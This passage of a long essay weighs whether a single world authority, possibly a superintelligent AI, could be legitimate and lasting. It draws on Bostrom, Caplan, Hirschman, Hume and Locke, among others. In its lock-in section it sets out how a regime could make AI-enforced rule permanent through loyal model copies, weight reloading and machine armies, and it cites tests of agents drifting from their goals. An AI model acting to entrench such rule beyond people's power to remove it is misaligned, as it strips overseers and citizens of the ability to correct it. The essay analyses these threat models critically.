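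Whether domination is also a wrong depends on how it comes about. If God exists, nobody put God in power over us, whereas a superintelligent ruler would exist because particular people built it. If the builders acted without the agreement of the people it would rule, they would wrong those people in the way the engineer wronged her neighbours, even if the AI then governed perfectly. An emergency might excuse the builders, but only for giving the AI as much power as the emergency required. The comparison with parents also counts against an AI that intends to rule permanently, because parents lose their power over their children as the children grow up, and good parents prepare them for this.

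## Exit, rivals and experiment: what is lost when there is no outside

An elected world parliament and a wise AI would govern very differently, but as a singleton, either would have nothing outside it. Other states remain when one goes bad, but Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

The historian Edward Gibbon saw the same danger in the Roman Empire. In 1776 he wrote of the emperor's victims that "to resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman*). A man banished to a barren island or the frozen Danube was still inside the empire. If he tried to cross the land and sea around him, someone would find him and send him back.

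### The five protections

Bostrom lists five things that can limit the damage when one state among many goes wrong, one of which is that competitors may overtake it. A state that stagnates loses wealth and power to its neighbours, and sometimes ceases to exist. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, gives the example of Poland-Lithuania, which lost the ability to get its people to cooperate. Its neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century. Competition removes weak governments, but it doesn't guarantee better ones. The Poles became subjects of Russia, Prussia and Austria, all absolute monarchies.

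Other states may also intervene by force, as the Allies did when they defeated and occupied Nazi Germany in 1945. How much this helps depends on who intervenes. Berman, in *Leaving Socialism Behind*, an essay openly hostile to socialism, describes how the part of Germany occupied by the Red Army became another dictatorship. Nuclear weapons have also weakened this protection, since few governments would invade a country that had them.

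Emigration helps the people who leave, and it can also help those who stay, because a ruler who is losing workers and taxpayers has a reason to govern better. The economist Albert Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, compares two countries that people were leaving in large numbers. About 15 in every thousand residents left Ireland each year in the late 1950s, mostly for Britain. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the country adopted a plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman notes that Britain's economic troubles may have been part of the reason. East Germany built the Berlin Wall to stop people from leaving.

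Technology and ideas can arrive from abroad even when nobody leaves. Turchin describes how European states, from the fifteenth century onwards, eagerly copied one another's cannon, drill and fortifications, as well as advances in finance and science. A badly run country could therefore benefit from discoveries it would never have made itself. But some of what it copied, such as better guns, could also help a bad government stay in power.

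Finally, a better society elsewhere can inspire reform or revolution. The Los Angeles Times (October 1989) reported that East Germans watched West German television every night and were sceptical of their own media. They could compare their lives with those of West Germans, who spoke the same language and, by a figure Berman cites, produced nearly twice as much per head. Once neighbouring countries eased their border controls, East Germans left in large numbers. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) argues that this flight and the mass demonstrations in the cities together brought down the regime.

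However, it took forty years, and East Germany had an unusually attractive neighbour. All five protections depend on what the outside is like, and they would be much weaker if every state had gone bad in the same way. Bostrom points out that none of them would work in a bad singleton.

### What divided Europe shows

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the Roman Empire's greatest contribution to the modern world was to disappear and never return. In a Stanford News interview, *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (2019), he said that a single empire provides peace but tends to stifle experiment and dissent to preserve the status quo. After Rome fell, he argued, rival powers had to fight, bargain and compromise, and over many centuries their competition led to modern science and economic growth.

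Political division can also aid discovery. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021), a review of Scheidel's book, draws on the economic historian Joel Mokyr to explain how it did so in Europe. Thinkers with unwelcome ideas could flee to another state, and conservative rulers could not coordinate to suppress them. Scholars across the continent also shared enough of a culture to read one another's work. In an empire, one decision can end a whole line of exploration. Ming China sent out great fleets at enormous expense in the early fifteenth century, then stopped when opinion at court changed.

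China's own history offers another test, because the country was sometimes divided, which allows useful comparisons within a single civilisation. Turchin cites research which found that the Chinese developed gunpowder weapons intensively in periods of division and hardly at all under unified regimes. Confucianism, Taoism and Legalism all emerged while rival states were fighting for control of the country.

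The rest of the argument is about restraining rulers. Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, calculate that between 1000 and 1799 Europe had an average of nearly 85 sovereign states, while China had 1.5. Both regions fought constantly, so war alone cannot explain why parliaments flourished only in Europe. They suggest that the difference lay in bargaining power:

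1. A ruler needs money from rich subjects to defend the state, and can either seize it or offer them political representation in return.
2. If the subjects ask for representation and the ruler refuses, they can stay or move abroad.
3. Where many small states lie close together, moving is easy, so the threat to leave is credible.
4. Such a ruler also faces attack from several directions and badly needs the subjects' loyalty. Granting representation is the better choice if that loyalty is worth more than the power given up.
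5. In a vast empire, moving abroad is so hard that the ruler can refuse, and the subjects will stay anyway.

Some details fit this account. During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, China's emperor ran out of money and asked the local gentry for help. In exchange, they got a better chance of placing their sons in the civil service, but they did not get a parliament. In Eastern Europe, lords restricted people's movement after the Black Death, and representative government was less likely to flourish there than in the West.

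Even so, the evidence for the whole thesis is only moderately strong. Europe and China differed in many ways, and Turchin mentions rival explanations based on English coal, access to the Americas, marriage customs and the Black Death. He is persuaded that competition between states was decisive for Europe's development, but not that the division of power within states was. Koyama finds the argument fairly persuasive, but says that nobody yet knows how much fragmentation mattered. *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (Jacobin, 2021) is sceptical, and notes that regions influenced one another's paths to modernity, which makes it hard to pick out one crucial cause.

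The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?* objects that history contains many other state systems on which to test Dincecco and Wang's theory. Dincecco and Wang themselves discuss one with a less hopeful result. In sub-Saharan Africa, land was plentiful and people could easily leave their rulers, which should have given them bargaining power. But labour was scarce, so states often fought to capture slaves, which may have led to lasting conflict.

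None of these cases shows what happens when there is no outside. Imperial China had neighbours, and steppe nomads attacked it repeatedly. If a distant and mostly hostile outside still restrained its emperors a little, a singleton could be worse than any empire on record.

### What rivalry cost

Scheidel acknowledges in an interview with Rorotoko that fragmentation caused much suffering in Europe and around the world. Koyama reports Scheidel's view that competition within Europe drove its states to send men and money overseas, so the peoples they colonised suffered for part of Europe's progress. The two world wars, which grew out of the same rivalries, killed about sixty million people, according to figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

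Schönholzer and Weese (2022), in *Creative Destruction in the European State System*, tried to measure the harms and benefits together. They combined maps of every change in Europe's state boundaries from 1000 to 1850 with city populations. Cities that changed hands but later returned to their old state temporarily lost about 11% of their population, while those that stayed with their new state grew by a similar amount and kept the gain. On average, cities moved to states under which cities grew faster. About half of the improvement came from better states taking cities from worse ones, and the rest from a general rise in the quality of states.

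A study of 209 states concludes that there can be too much competition as well as too little, and that in some periods Europe might have done better with slower change and less violence. Because it covers so many states, it is better evidence than a single comparison between Europe and China. But it measures the growth of cities, and a city can grow under a ruler who gives its people no say.

Unity had benefits for ordinary people too. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng argue that China's unity led to lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left it more exposed to occasional disasters. Europe had more wars, but the most devastating wars before modern times took place in China. A singleton might take this pattern further, with long periods of peace and a small chance of a disaster that affects everyone.

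Europe's cities could recover from their wars because no army then could kill everybody. Rivals with nuclear or engineered biological weapons might not survive to learn from a mistake, so the past benefits of competition are a poor guide to whether it is still worth the risk.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how these risks compare. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that in any century a free state has a 10% chance of turning tyrannical, and a tyrannical state has a 50% chance of recovering. The share of tyrannies, *p*, settles at the level where as many states turn as recover:

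0.10 × (1 − *p*) = 0.50 × *p*, so *p* = 1/6, or about 17%.

Now suppose that a singleton is ten times safer, with only a 1% chance of turning in any century, but that it never recovers. The chance that it has turned after *n* centuries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after ten centuries and 63% after a hundred. It passes 17% after about eighteen centuries, so someone who cared only about the next thousand years would choose the singleton, unlike someone who cared about the distant future. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the singleton is ten times safer, because if it turned as easily as an ordinary state, the chance would be 65% after ten centuries.

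Separate states might also destroy humanity in a war. The table gives the chance that people in a given place are both alive and free, for different risks of extinction per century.

| | After 10 centuries | After 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate states, no risk of extinction | 83% | 83% |
| Separate states, 0.5% risk | 79% | 50% |
| Separate states, 1% risk | 75% | 31% |
| Singleton, no risk of extinction | 90% | 37% |

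If separate states face a 0.5% risk of extinction each century, they still come out ahead, but only after about 36 centuries. At 1% they never do, because extinction is then as likely each century as the singleton's turn to tyranny, and a sixth of the separate states are tyrannical in the meantime. In the very long run, the comparison depends on whether extinction or the singleton's permanent tyranny is more likely per century.

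The model treats extinction and permanent tyranny as equally bad, which many people would dispute. It also assumes that a singleton carries no risk of extinction, although the civil war that Waltz feared could be as deadly as a war between states. The assumption about recovery matters most. If a tyrannical singleton had even a 5% chance of recovering each century, the chance that the singleton was tyrannical at any given time would never exceed 17%, and it would do at least as well as separate states even if those states never went to war. The model's case against the singleton therefore depends on a recovery rate close to zero, which might be realistic if AI could make a regime permanent.

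### Diversity inside a singleton

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside it. For example, a world federation could have provinces with different tax systems, schools and customs, and let its citizens live in any of them. If one province were badly run, all five protections could apply. Other provinces would overtake it, its people could leave, good ideas would reach it, its neighbours would set an example, and the federal government could step in.

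In some ways this would be better than the present world. No province could build a wall to keep people in or turn newcomers away at the border, and provinces could compete without going to war. Comparison would still restrain local rulers. The German essay *Der Wettbewerb der Staaten als Erfolgsgeheimnis Europas* explains that even citizens who cannot move can judge their government better by comparing it with others. In a democracy, though, comparison restrains rulers only if a majority protests, while exit can protect minorities too because it works when just a few people leave.

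A federation of this kind would do less for discovery. Provinces could try different ways of running schools, but everyone would share whatever rules the federal government set for the whole world. A change of opinion in that government could end a useful line of medical research everywhere, as a change of opinion ended the Ming voyages, and no province could continue the research to show what the ban had prevented.

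Differences between provinces protect people least against the central government, where they would need protection most. Someone who moves from one province to another is still under the same supreme authority, like Gibbon's exile on his island. A good singleton might keep its provinces different, but a bad one, which is what people need protection from, could abolish the differences. Still, provinces with their own police, courts and traditions might be slow to obey. That could delay a tyranny, and possibly prevent one if the central government had to rely on local officials to carry out its orders.

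### Exit by permission

A guaranteed right to move between provinces would be only a partial form of exit. It would protect people against bad local rulers, employers and neighbours, but not against the authority that grants it, which could withdraw the right when people most wanted to use it. East Germany's government did something similar in 1961, when it closed the border with West Berlin.

Defenders of a singleton can fairly reply that exit has nearly always required permission. Someone who wants to emigrate today may need it from both the country they are leaving and the country they hope to enter. But no single government controls every border. East Germany could close its border, but it could not stop Hungary from opening its own in 1989.

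People have sometimes escaped a ruler's control without permission by hiding their wealth. Hirschman recalls Montesquieu's praise for the bill of exchange, a written promise of payment that let merchants send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Kings who could no longer seize that wealth had to govern more wisely. This kind of escape works only if the ruler can't see it, so it would probably not survive the surveillance that Bostrom thinks might help a singleton form.

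Rulers may also let people leave because it suits them. Hirschman observes that a regime usually becomes stronger in the short run when its opponents go, which is why some regimes expel them. A singleton could get a similar benefit by encouraging its critics to gather in one remote province. But losing reformers may harm a country for generations. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848, and *Exit and Voice* found that places with more emigration in that period later gave the Nazi Party a larger share of the vote. This evidence is only suggestive, because the link is statistical and a great deal else happened in the intervening eighty years.

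By the same reasoning, having no exit may have an advantage, because people who cannot leave may try harder to improve the place where they are. Hirschman thinks this happened with the owners of capital in the largest capitalist countries. They had nowhere better to take their money, so they worked to influence public opinion and accepted some reforms. But they could speak freely and had influence to use. In imperial China, where leaving was hard and subjects had no parliament, more than 65% of the conflicts that Dincecco and Wang counted were rebellions and civil wars. When rulers do not listen, being unable to leave may lead people to revolt instead of speaking up, and a singleton could put down the revolts.

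### How much exit people have today

Most people would personally lose little freedom of exit if a singleton formed, because they have so little now. Almost all habitable land belongs to some state, so leaving one means persuading another to let you in. Fewer than one person in twenty lives outside the country where they were born. Many of the rest are happy where they are, but many others lack the money, skills or passport to be admitted elsewhere. This is also a problem for the view that people consent to a government by choosing to stay.

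Exit is unequal as well as scarce. Hirschman points out that differences in wealth determine who can move, and money moves more easily than people. When a government plans to tax their capital, the rich can send it abroad and so block reforms that would help everyone else. A world authority could stop this, which would benefit poorer citizens.

Still, people who will never emigrate can benefit because others might. Ireland's plan was meant for the people who stayed, and most of the East Germans who got rid of their government had not left the country. A singleton would take this indirect protection away from everyone, including the great majority who have no other kind.

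AI may weaken exit as a check on rulers even if the world stays divided, since a ruler with an automated economy might be glad to see discontented people leave. Exit could still save the lives of those who managed to reach another country.

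## Whether AI would make a bad world order permanent

A tyrannical singleton would have no foreign rivals to bring it down, but many tyrannies have fallen for internal reasons. Lock-in means fixing institutions or values so firmly that later people cannot change them. Some researchers think AI could lock in a world order, good or bad, for as long as civilisation lasts. Others think any order without a rival would break apart.

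### How past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst regimes of the twentieth century in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Only military defeat ended Nazi Germany. Caplan says Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, but this overlooks the officers who tried and failed to kill him in 1944. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and milder leaders succeeded them. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and made it the party line that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised committed communists. In China, Deng Xiaoping returned farming to private hands in all but name.

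Economic failure threatened communist regimes less than one might expect. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks later leaders became unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for the system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Gorbachev's generation, he wrote in a 2010 Econlib post, "just weren't evil enough to retain power". If he is right, poverty weakened these regimes mainly because their leaders could compare it with conditions in other countries.

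A regime can also fall because the people who carry out its orders stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power the same day.

All this is based on few cases, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as essentially a single case. He also notes that ordinary dictatorships, which do not try to remake human nature, have lasted much longer than totalitarian ones. A moderately bad singleton might therefore be harder to end than a totalitarian one.

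### What a world state would remove

Totalitarian rulers have faced a dilemma. If they let future leaders see the outside world, some will lose faith in the system. If they shut it out, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, they stop learning from other countries and fall behind, until a neighbour can remove them at little risk.

A world state would escape this dilemma because there would be no other states. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it last, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only those changes that threaten the regime.

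Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall in that time, and 25% if it falls to one. The 0.1% is low almost by definition, since a world of two hundred countries has no world government. The 25% is more informative, though it is still a guess. Caplan thinks a single world state would probably avoid lasting totalitarianism, but that the risk would be far too high to accept for modest benefits.

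Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might be the better protection against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was that it would later decay, with no free country left outside it. He doubted that a country with a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subjugate the rest, but an intelligence explosion might make even a short lead sufficient.

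### How AI could remove the rest

Even without foreign rivals, a tyranny would depend on soldiers and officials, and its leaders would still die. A machine workforce would remove the need for human soldiers and officials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes drones and robots that always follow a dictator's orders, so he would no longer need a coalition of supporters who could desert him.

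*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI also makes mass surveillance much cheaper. But Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make totalitarian rule last longer, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party, as Gorbachev's career suggests. Reliable lie detection might find that person even though street cameras would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that researchers are already testing AI for lie detection.

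Succession is the hardest problem for a tyranny, and AI might solve it by copying. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, called this a weak point of his own case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, because no in-depth technical report supported it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the first full statement of the argument in *AGI and Lock-In*. They say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at the moment when the range of ways it could turn out in the long run becomes much smaller. A locked-in society could therefore still change, but only within limits. William MacAskill summarises their method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025):

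1. The dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI control of the police and the military, or builds all their AI systems to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making systems that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

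MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A regime could also regularly replace its AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model. A dictator might train an AI to imitate himself. If Stalin had been able to do this in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him.

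The population might be loyal too, if it consisted mostly of digital minds that the regime had designed. MacAskill points out that a ruler whose subjects were certain never to rebel would not need to spy on or frighten them, so a permanent dictatorship might not look totalitarian.

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a 10% chance of falling in the first period, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third, and that the risk keeps halving as the periods double. It would then have about an 81% chance of never falling. If the risk stayed at 10% per period while the periods kept doubling, the regime would almost certainly fall eventually, but it would still have about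 a 35% chance of lasting ten thousand years. People might therefore lose their last real chance to remove a government long before it had the means to rule forever.

Separate states could also lock in a bad arrangement. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries whose automated armies verifiably cannot break a treaty, even if both governments later regret it. But a third country could still challenge the two countries.

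### The argument that singletons fall apart

Wolf Tivy rejects all of this in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023). He argues that a singleton would not hold together because it would have nothing outside itself to act against. In his view, minds and states are unified only while they have something to act against, and they soon divide again when it is gone.

Tivy thinks the values of a single world authority would not last either, because any order that succeeds changes the world its values were made for. Americans prized liberty in the eighteenth century, when the idea was clear, but he thinks its success has made it ambiguous and sometimes harmful. Finally, he argues that a large agent has to divide its work among parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies, industries and cities, which have their own politics and conflicting interests even if they share the same ultimate aims. A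 superintelligent dictator would either lose control as these parts learned to evade him, or take on so much of their work that his mind became divided. The parts would then compete for supremacy and sometimes go to war, and war would destroy any value that did not help them to win.

Some history supports the claim about unity. The alliance that defeated Hitler split into two hostile camps within a few years of its victory. But Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns faced little foreign threat and was mostly at peace for more than two centuries. Its government fell fifteen years after American warships arrived in 1853, which fits Caplan's view of outside pressure better than Tivy's.

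Most of Tivy's evidence also comes from humans, who have separate interests and eventually die. Copies of one AI would at least start with the same aims. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson doubts that this is enough to lock in values. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software does not age but still "rots". But software rots mainly because people change the systems around it, and a regime willing to stagnate could forbid such changes.

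Tests of current AI agents give some support to both sides. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to this goal when pressed to abandon it. But when these models were given the records of weaker agents that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves. So a fresh copy of a loyal AI might become disloyal by reading its predecessors' files. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered, so such systems could not protect a constitution for a thousand years. An AI able to control the world would be far more capable, but the tests show that perfect copies of its weights would not be enough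 to preserve its goals.

Tivy's strongest point is about values. Suppose a constitution protects "every citizen", and people later create digital minds that can split into many copies. Reloading the original AGI would not settle how many citizens there were, because the constitution's writers had never considered the question. The AI would have to extend the rule, and someone would have to judge whether the extension was faithful. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no standard way to tell whether an AI's goals have drifted or it has sensibly adapted to new information.

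But an instruction to keep one family in power needs much less interpretation than an instruction to protect liberty. Tivy concedes that values can be stable when they come directly from a system's need to survive and spread. Change may therefore weaken a good singleton's ideals faster than it weakens a bad one's hold on power.

Internal conflict would not necessarily free anyone either. One faction could win and rule as harshly as before, or the factions could settle into a few permanent tyrannies, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Caplan thinks these would be more stable than the tyrannies of the last century because none would have a free neighbour. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, since "machine loyalty" is not really loyalty and no ruler can imprison a disobedient AI. This gives dictators good reason to fear their AI, but their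 subjects might only end up ruled by the AI instead.

### What the theorems prove

Tivy also appeals to mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has rules a machine can check, then it cannot prove some arithmetical truths and cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem says that such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Alfred Tarski showed that the language of arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

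These results create a difficulty for an AI that trusts only what it can prove. If it builds a successor that reasons with the same system, it cannot prove in general that whatever the successor proves will be true, so it has no blanket reason to approve the successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make AI safe, spent years looking for a type of agent that would provably keep its values, but Tivy reports that the institute failed and gave up.

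The theorems are sound, but they do not show that a singleton is impossible. They rule out certain guarantees that would cover every case, but a regime only needs a low risk of failure. Nobody can write a program that correctly determines, for every possible program, whether it stops, but engineers can prove that many particular programs do. Suppose each year's update to a regime's AI had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. Even without proof that it was stable, the regime would have about a 99.9% chance of keeping its goals for a thousand years.

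The same theorems apply to an agent with rivals, so they cannot explain why an agent would collapse after losing its last rival. They are a bigger problem for anyone who argues that people should accept a singleton because its continued benevolence is mathematically guaranteed.

### Power held on trust

For the people living under it, a world order is effectively permanent if neither they nor their descendants will ever have a chance to change it. No order could literally last forever. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) points out that even a singleton would probably not survive the end of the universe.

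Permanence makes a bad ruler worse, because the harm does not end, but it also casts doubt on a good ruler's right to rule. Locke described political power as a trust, which the people may take back if those who hold it betray them. Suppose a lawyer manages an orphan's inheritance. She may do it well for years without interference, but she is a trustee only because a court could remove her if she stole the money. If nobody could ever remove her, the money would in effect be hers, and the orphan would depend on her generosity. Similarly, a ruler whom nobody could ever remove would in effect own the world, and everyone would depend on its generosity, however well it governed.

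This objection applies only to rulers who cannot be removed, so a lasting world republic would escape it if voters could amend the constitution. The objection would apply to an AI that enforced a fixed constitution, even an excellent one, because people who found a fault in it could not correct it, and those born later would never have had a say. A regime could also keep a procedure for its own removal but design subjects who would never want to use it, in which case their loyalty would not show that it held power on trust.

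Some permanence might still be worth having. MacAskill asks whether it would be reckless to leave open the chance that fascists take over later. In *What We Owe the Future*, he suggests locking in a few institutions, including international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson raises the serious objection that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could use that strength to lock in the world's values itself.

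If Tivy is right that singletons are unstable, no ruler could keep power forever, which weakens the objection about trust. But it also weakens the argument from necessity, because people would have given up their separate armies and any chance of leaving in return for a peace that ended in civil war, fought with the weapons of a superintelligent state. Anyone who defends a singleton as a source of lasting peace therefore needs one that will not collapse in violence but that its people can still change peacefully. Some democracies have avoided violent collapse and allowed peaceful change for generations, though always with other countries around them.

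## Consent: who could authorise a single world authority

Power held on trust has to come from someone. Locke thought it came from the people's consent, and Simmons still thinks that only consent can give a state the right to rule particular people. On that view, a single world authority would need the consent of everyone it governed. People can consent in words, by their conduct or by voting. Some philosophers also count the consent people would have given if asked.

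### Express consent

Few people have ever expressly consented to a government, apart from immigrants who swear an oath of citizenship. AI could make it practical to ask everyone, by explaining a proposed world constitution to each adult in their own language and recording the answer. But some people would refuse. A singleton would have to stop them from building up a rival power, or it would no longer be a singleton. Someone who agrees with Simmons could say that the authority may stop refusers from harming others, as anyone may in self-defence, but may not tax them or run their lives. It would then have the right to rule only the people who had consented.

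Consent also has to be informed and free. A project that hoped to rule could steer people towards agreeing, without lying, if it supplied the AI that explained the choice to them.

### Hume's man on the ship

Locke thought that anyone who lives in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), answered that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no free choice to leave. He wrote that we might as well claim a man consents to a ship captain's rule by staying on board, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

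Staying in a country shows consent only if leaving is a tolerable option. Today it sometimes is, at least for people with money and the right passport. Under a single world authority, there would be nowhere else to go. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws, but such an authority would have no foreigners. He also concluded that subjects have no freedom of choice when their ruler forbids them to leave, as in old Muscovy, which punished travel with death.

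Voting in a singleton's elections or taking its medicines would not show that a person accepted its authority either, because refusing would not release her from it. She might vote only because the winner will rule her whether she votes or not, and she might take the medicines because nobody else makes any.

### Hypothetical consent

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would almost certainly agree. A defender of a single world authority could likewise argue that reasonable people would agree to one if they understood the dangers of doing without it. Adelstein's AI, which would follow the views people would reach after careful reflection, relies on a similar idea.

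The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If people would have agreed to some terms, that is evidence that the terms are fair, but it does not show that anyone has accepted them. A surgeon can presume the consent of an unconscious patient only because the patient cannot be asked. A project that has years to ask people and chooses not to does not have that excuse.

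Hume thought that governments do not need consent, although he called it the "best and most sacred" foundation where it exists. He argued that people should keep their promises because society could not survive otherwise, and that this reason also directly supports obeying a government, so a promise to obey adds nothing. His view is therefore a version of the argument from necessity, and it has the same difficulty in choosing a ruler. Hume admits that the lawful sovereign is often very hard to identify, and he gives great weight to long possession of power, which favours existing governments over a new authority that would replace them.

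Reglitz (2015), in *Political legitimacy without a claim*, worries that insisting on democratic authorisation would leave global problems unsolved, because solving them requires global authorities and democratically authorised ones are unlikely to exist soon. He proposes "global service authorities" whose legitimacy would not depend on a vote. His proposal is more plausible for a body that coordinates vaccine supplies than for one that controls every army, since people can tolerate a mistake by the first but may not survive one by the second.

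### Majorities and governments

Locke held that a majority can bind only people who have already agreed to form one community with it. On this view, a world referendum could not replace unanimous consent, because a vote on whether to form a world community cannot assume that the community already exists. Even if 72% of humanity voted yes and 28% voted no, about 2.3 billion people would have refused. They might never get another chance to change the outcome, whereas voters who lose a national election can try again in a few years.

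In practice, a few people usually decide for many. Hume pointed out that in the English revolution of 1688, a majority of about seven hundred people changed the succession for nearly ten million. He thought that even in democratic Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had voted for them.

Governments could instead consent on behalf of their peoples by signing a treaty, as they do when they join international organisations. But a government may agree to something its people reject. Norway's government signed treaties to join what is now the European Union in 1972 and again in 1994, and both times Norwegians voted against joining. Locke thought a legislature had no right to hand its power to make laws to anyone else, because the people had only lent it that power. The problem is worse in a dictatorship, where a signature might show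 only that the dictator agreed.

A better rule would be to hold a separate referendum in each country and bind each people only if its own majority agreed. This fits Kleingeld's reading of Kant, which holds that outsiders wrong a people by forcing it into a union. Minorities within each country would still have to accept the result, as they do now. The rule could also prevent a singleton from forming. Tuvalu could stay outside a world authority without threatening it, but if China or the United States refused, the authority could become supreme only by force.

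### People nobody can ask

Most of the people a lasting singleton would govern do not exist yet. Hume noted that if generations replaced one another all at once, as butterflies do, each could choose its own government. Human generations overlap, so children are born under laws their parents made. He thought stability required the young to mostly follow these laws. But he also noted that republican writers would never accept that fathers' consent could bind their children.

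A representative can speak for future people but cannot consent for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their long-term planning but cannot veto their decisions. A world authority could have a commissioner with more power, but even a perfect one could only argue for what future people will probably need. The living can come closest to asking their descendants for consent by leaving them a real opportunity to reject the authority.

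Digital minds raise a further problem, because someone designs them. If a company builds a million minds that are all delighted to live under its rule, their agreement is evidence that it can design minds to agree. Their consent might count for more if their makers had no stake in the answer, or if independent investigators could check that nobody had designed them to give a particular answer. Copying also makes it unclear how many minds have consented, which is a separate question from how many votes digital citizens should have. If one mind agrees and then makes a thousand copies of itself, each copy remembers agreeing, but none has had a choice of its own.

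### What the public says it wants

Supporters and opponents of world government have often assumed that most people would reject it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this by surveying about 42,000 people online between 2018 and 2021, in 17 countries that contain 54% of the world's population. They randomly divided each national sample into groups and described a different kind of world government to each.

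One group heard only the words "world government". Another heard that it would be democratic, with free and fair elections or other ways for people everywhere to take part. A third heard that it would have the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth heard both descriptions. In 2021 the researchers added versions that focused on COVID-19. Because people were assigned to groups at random, differences in support between the groups must come mainly from the descriptions.

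| Kind of world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details given | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Focused on COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and focused on COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries rejected a world government when the researchers gave no details about it. When the researchers described it as both democratic and focused on global issues, majorities supported it in every country except the United States. In the other countries, support was lowest in Russia (56%) and Argentina (58%), and it was between 75% and 82% in seven countries, including India, Egypt, South Korea and Hungary. In the United States, 55% opposed this version and 70% opposed the one described without details.

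Support tended to be higher in poorer, weaker, less free and more populous countries. Average support for the democratic version focused on global issues was 64% in free countries and 74% in countries that were partly free or not free. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in weaker countries may hope to gain influence and rights, while people in powerful ones fear losing their privileges. That is plausible, but the four national traits often occur together, and 17 countries are too few to separate their effects reliably.

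The survey shows that public opinion does not rule out a world government, but much of the support is mild. Respondents chose from six answers, ranging from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option. The 69% who favoured the democratic version focused on global issues include the 28% of respondents who only "somewhat" supported it. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, commissioned a survey in 101 countries that allowed a neutral answer. In that survey, 40% favoured a world parliament, 27% opposed it and 33% were neutral.

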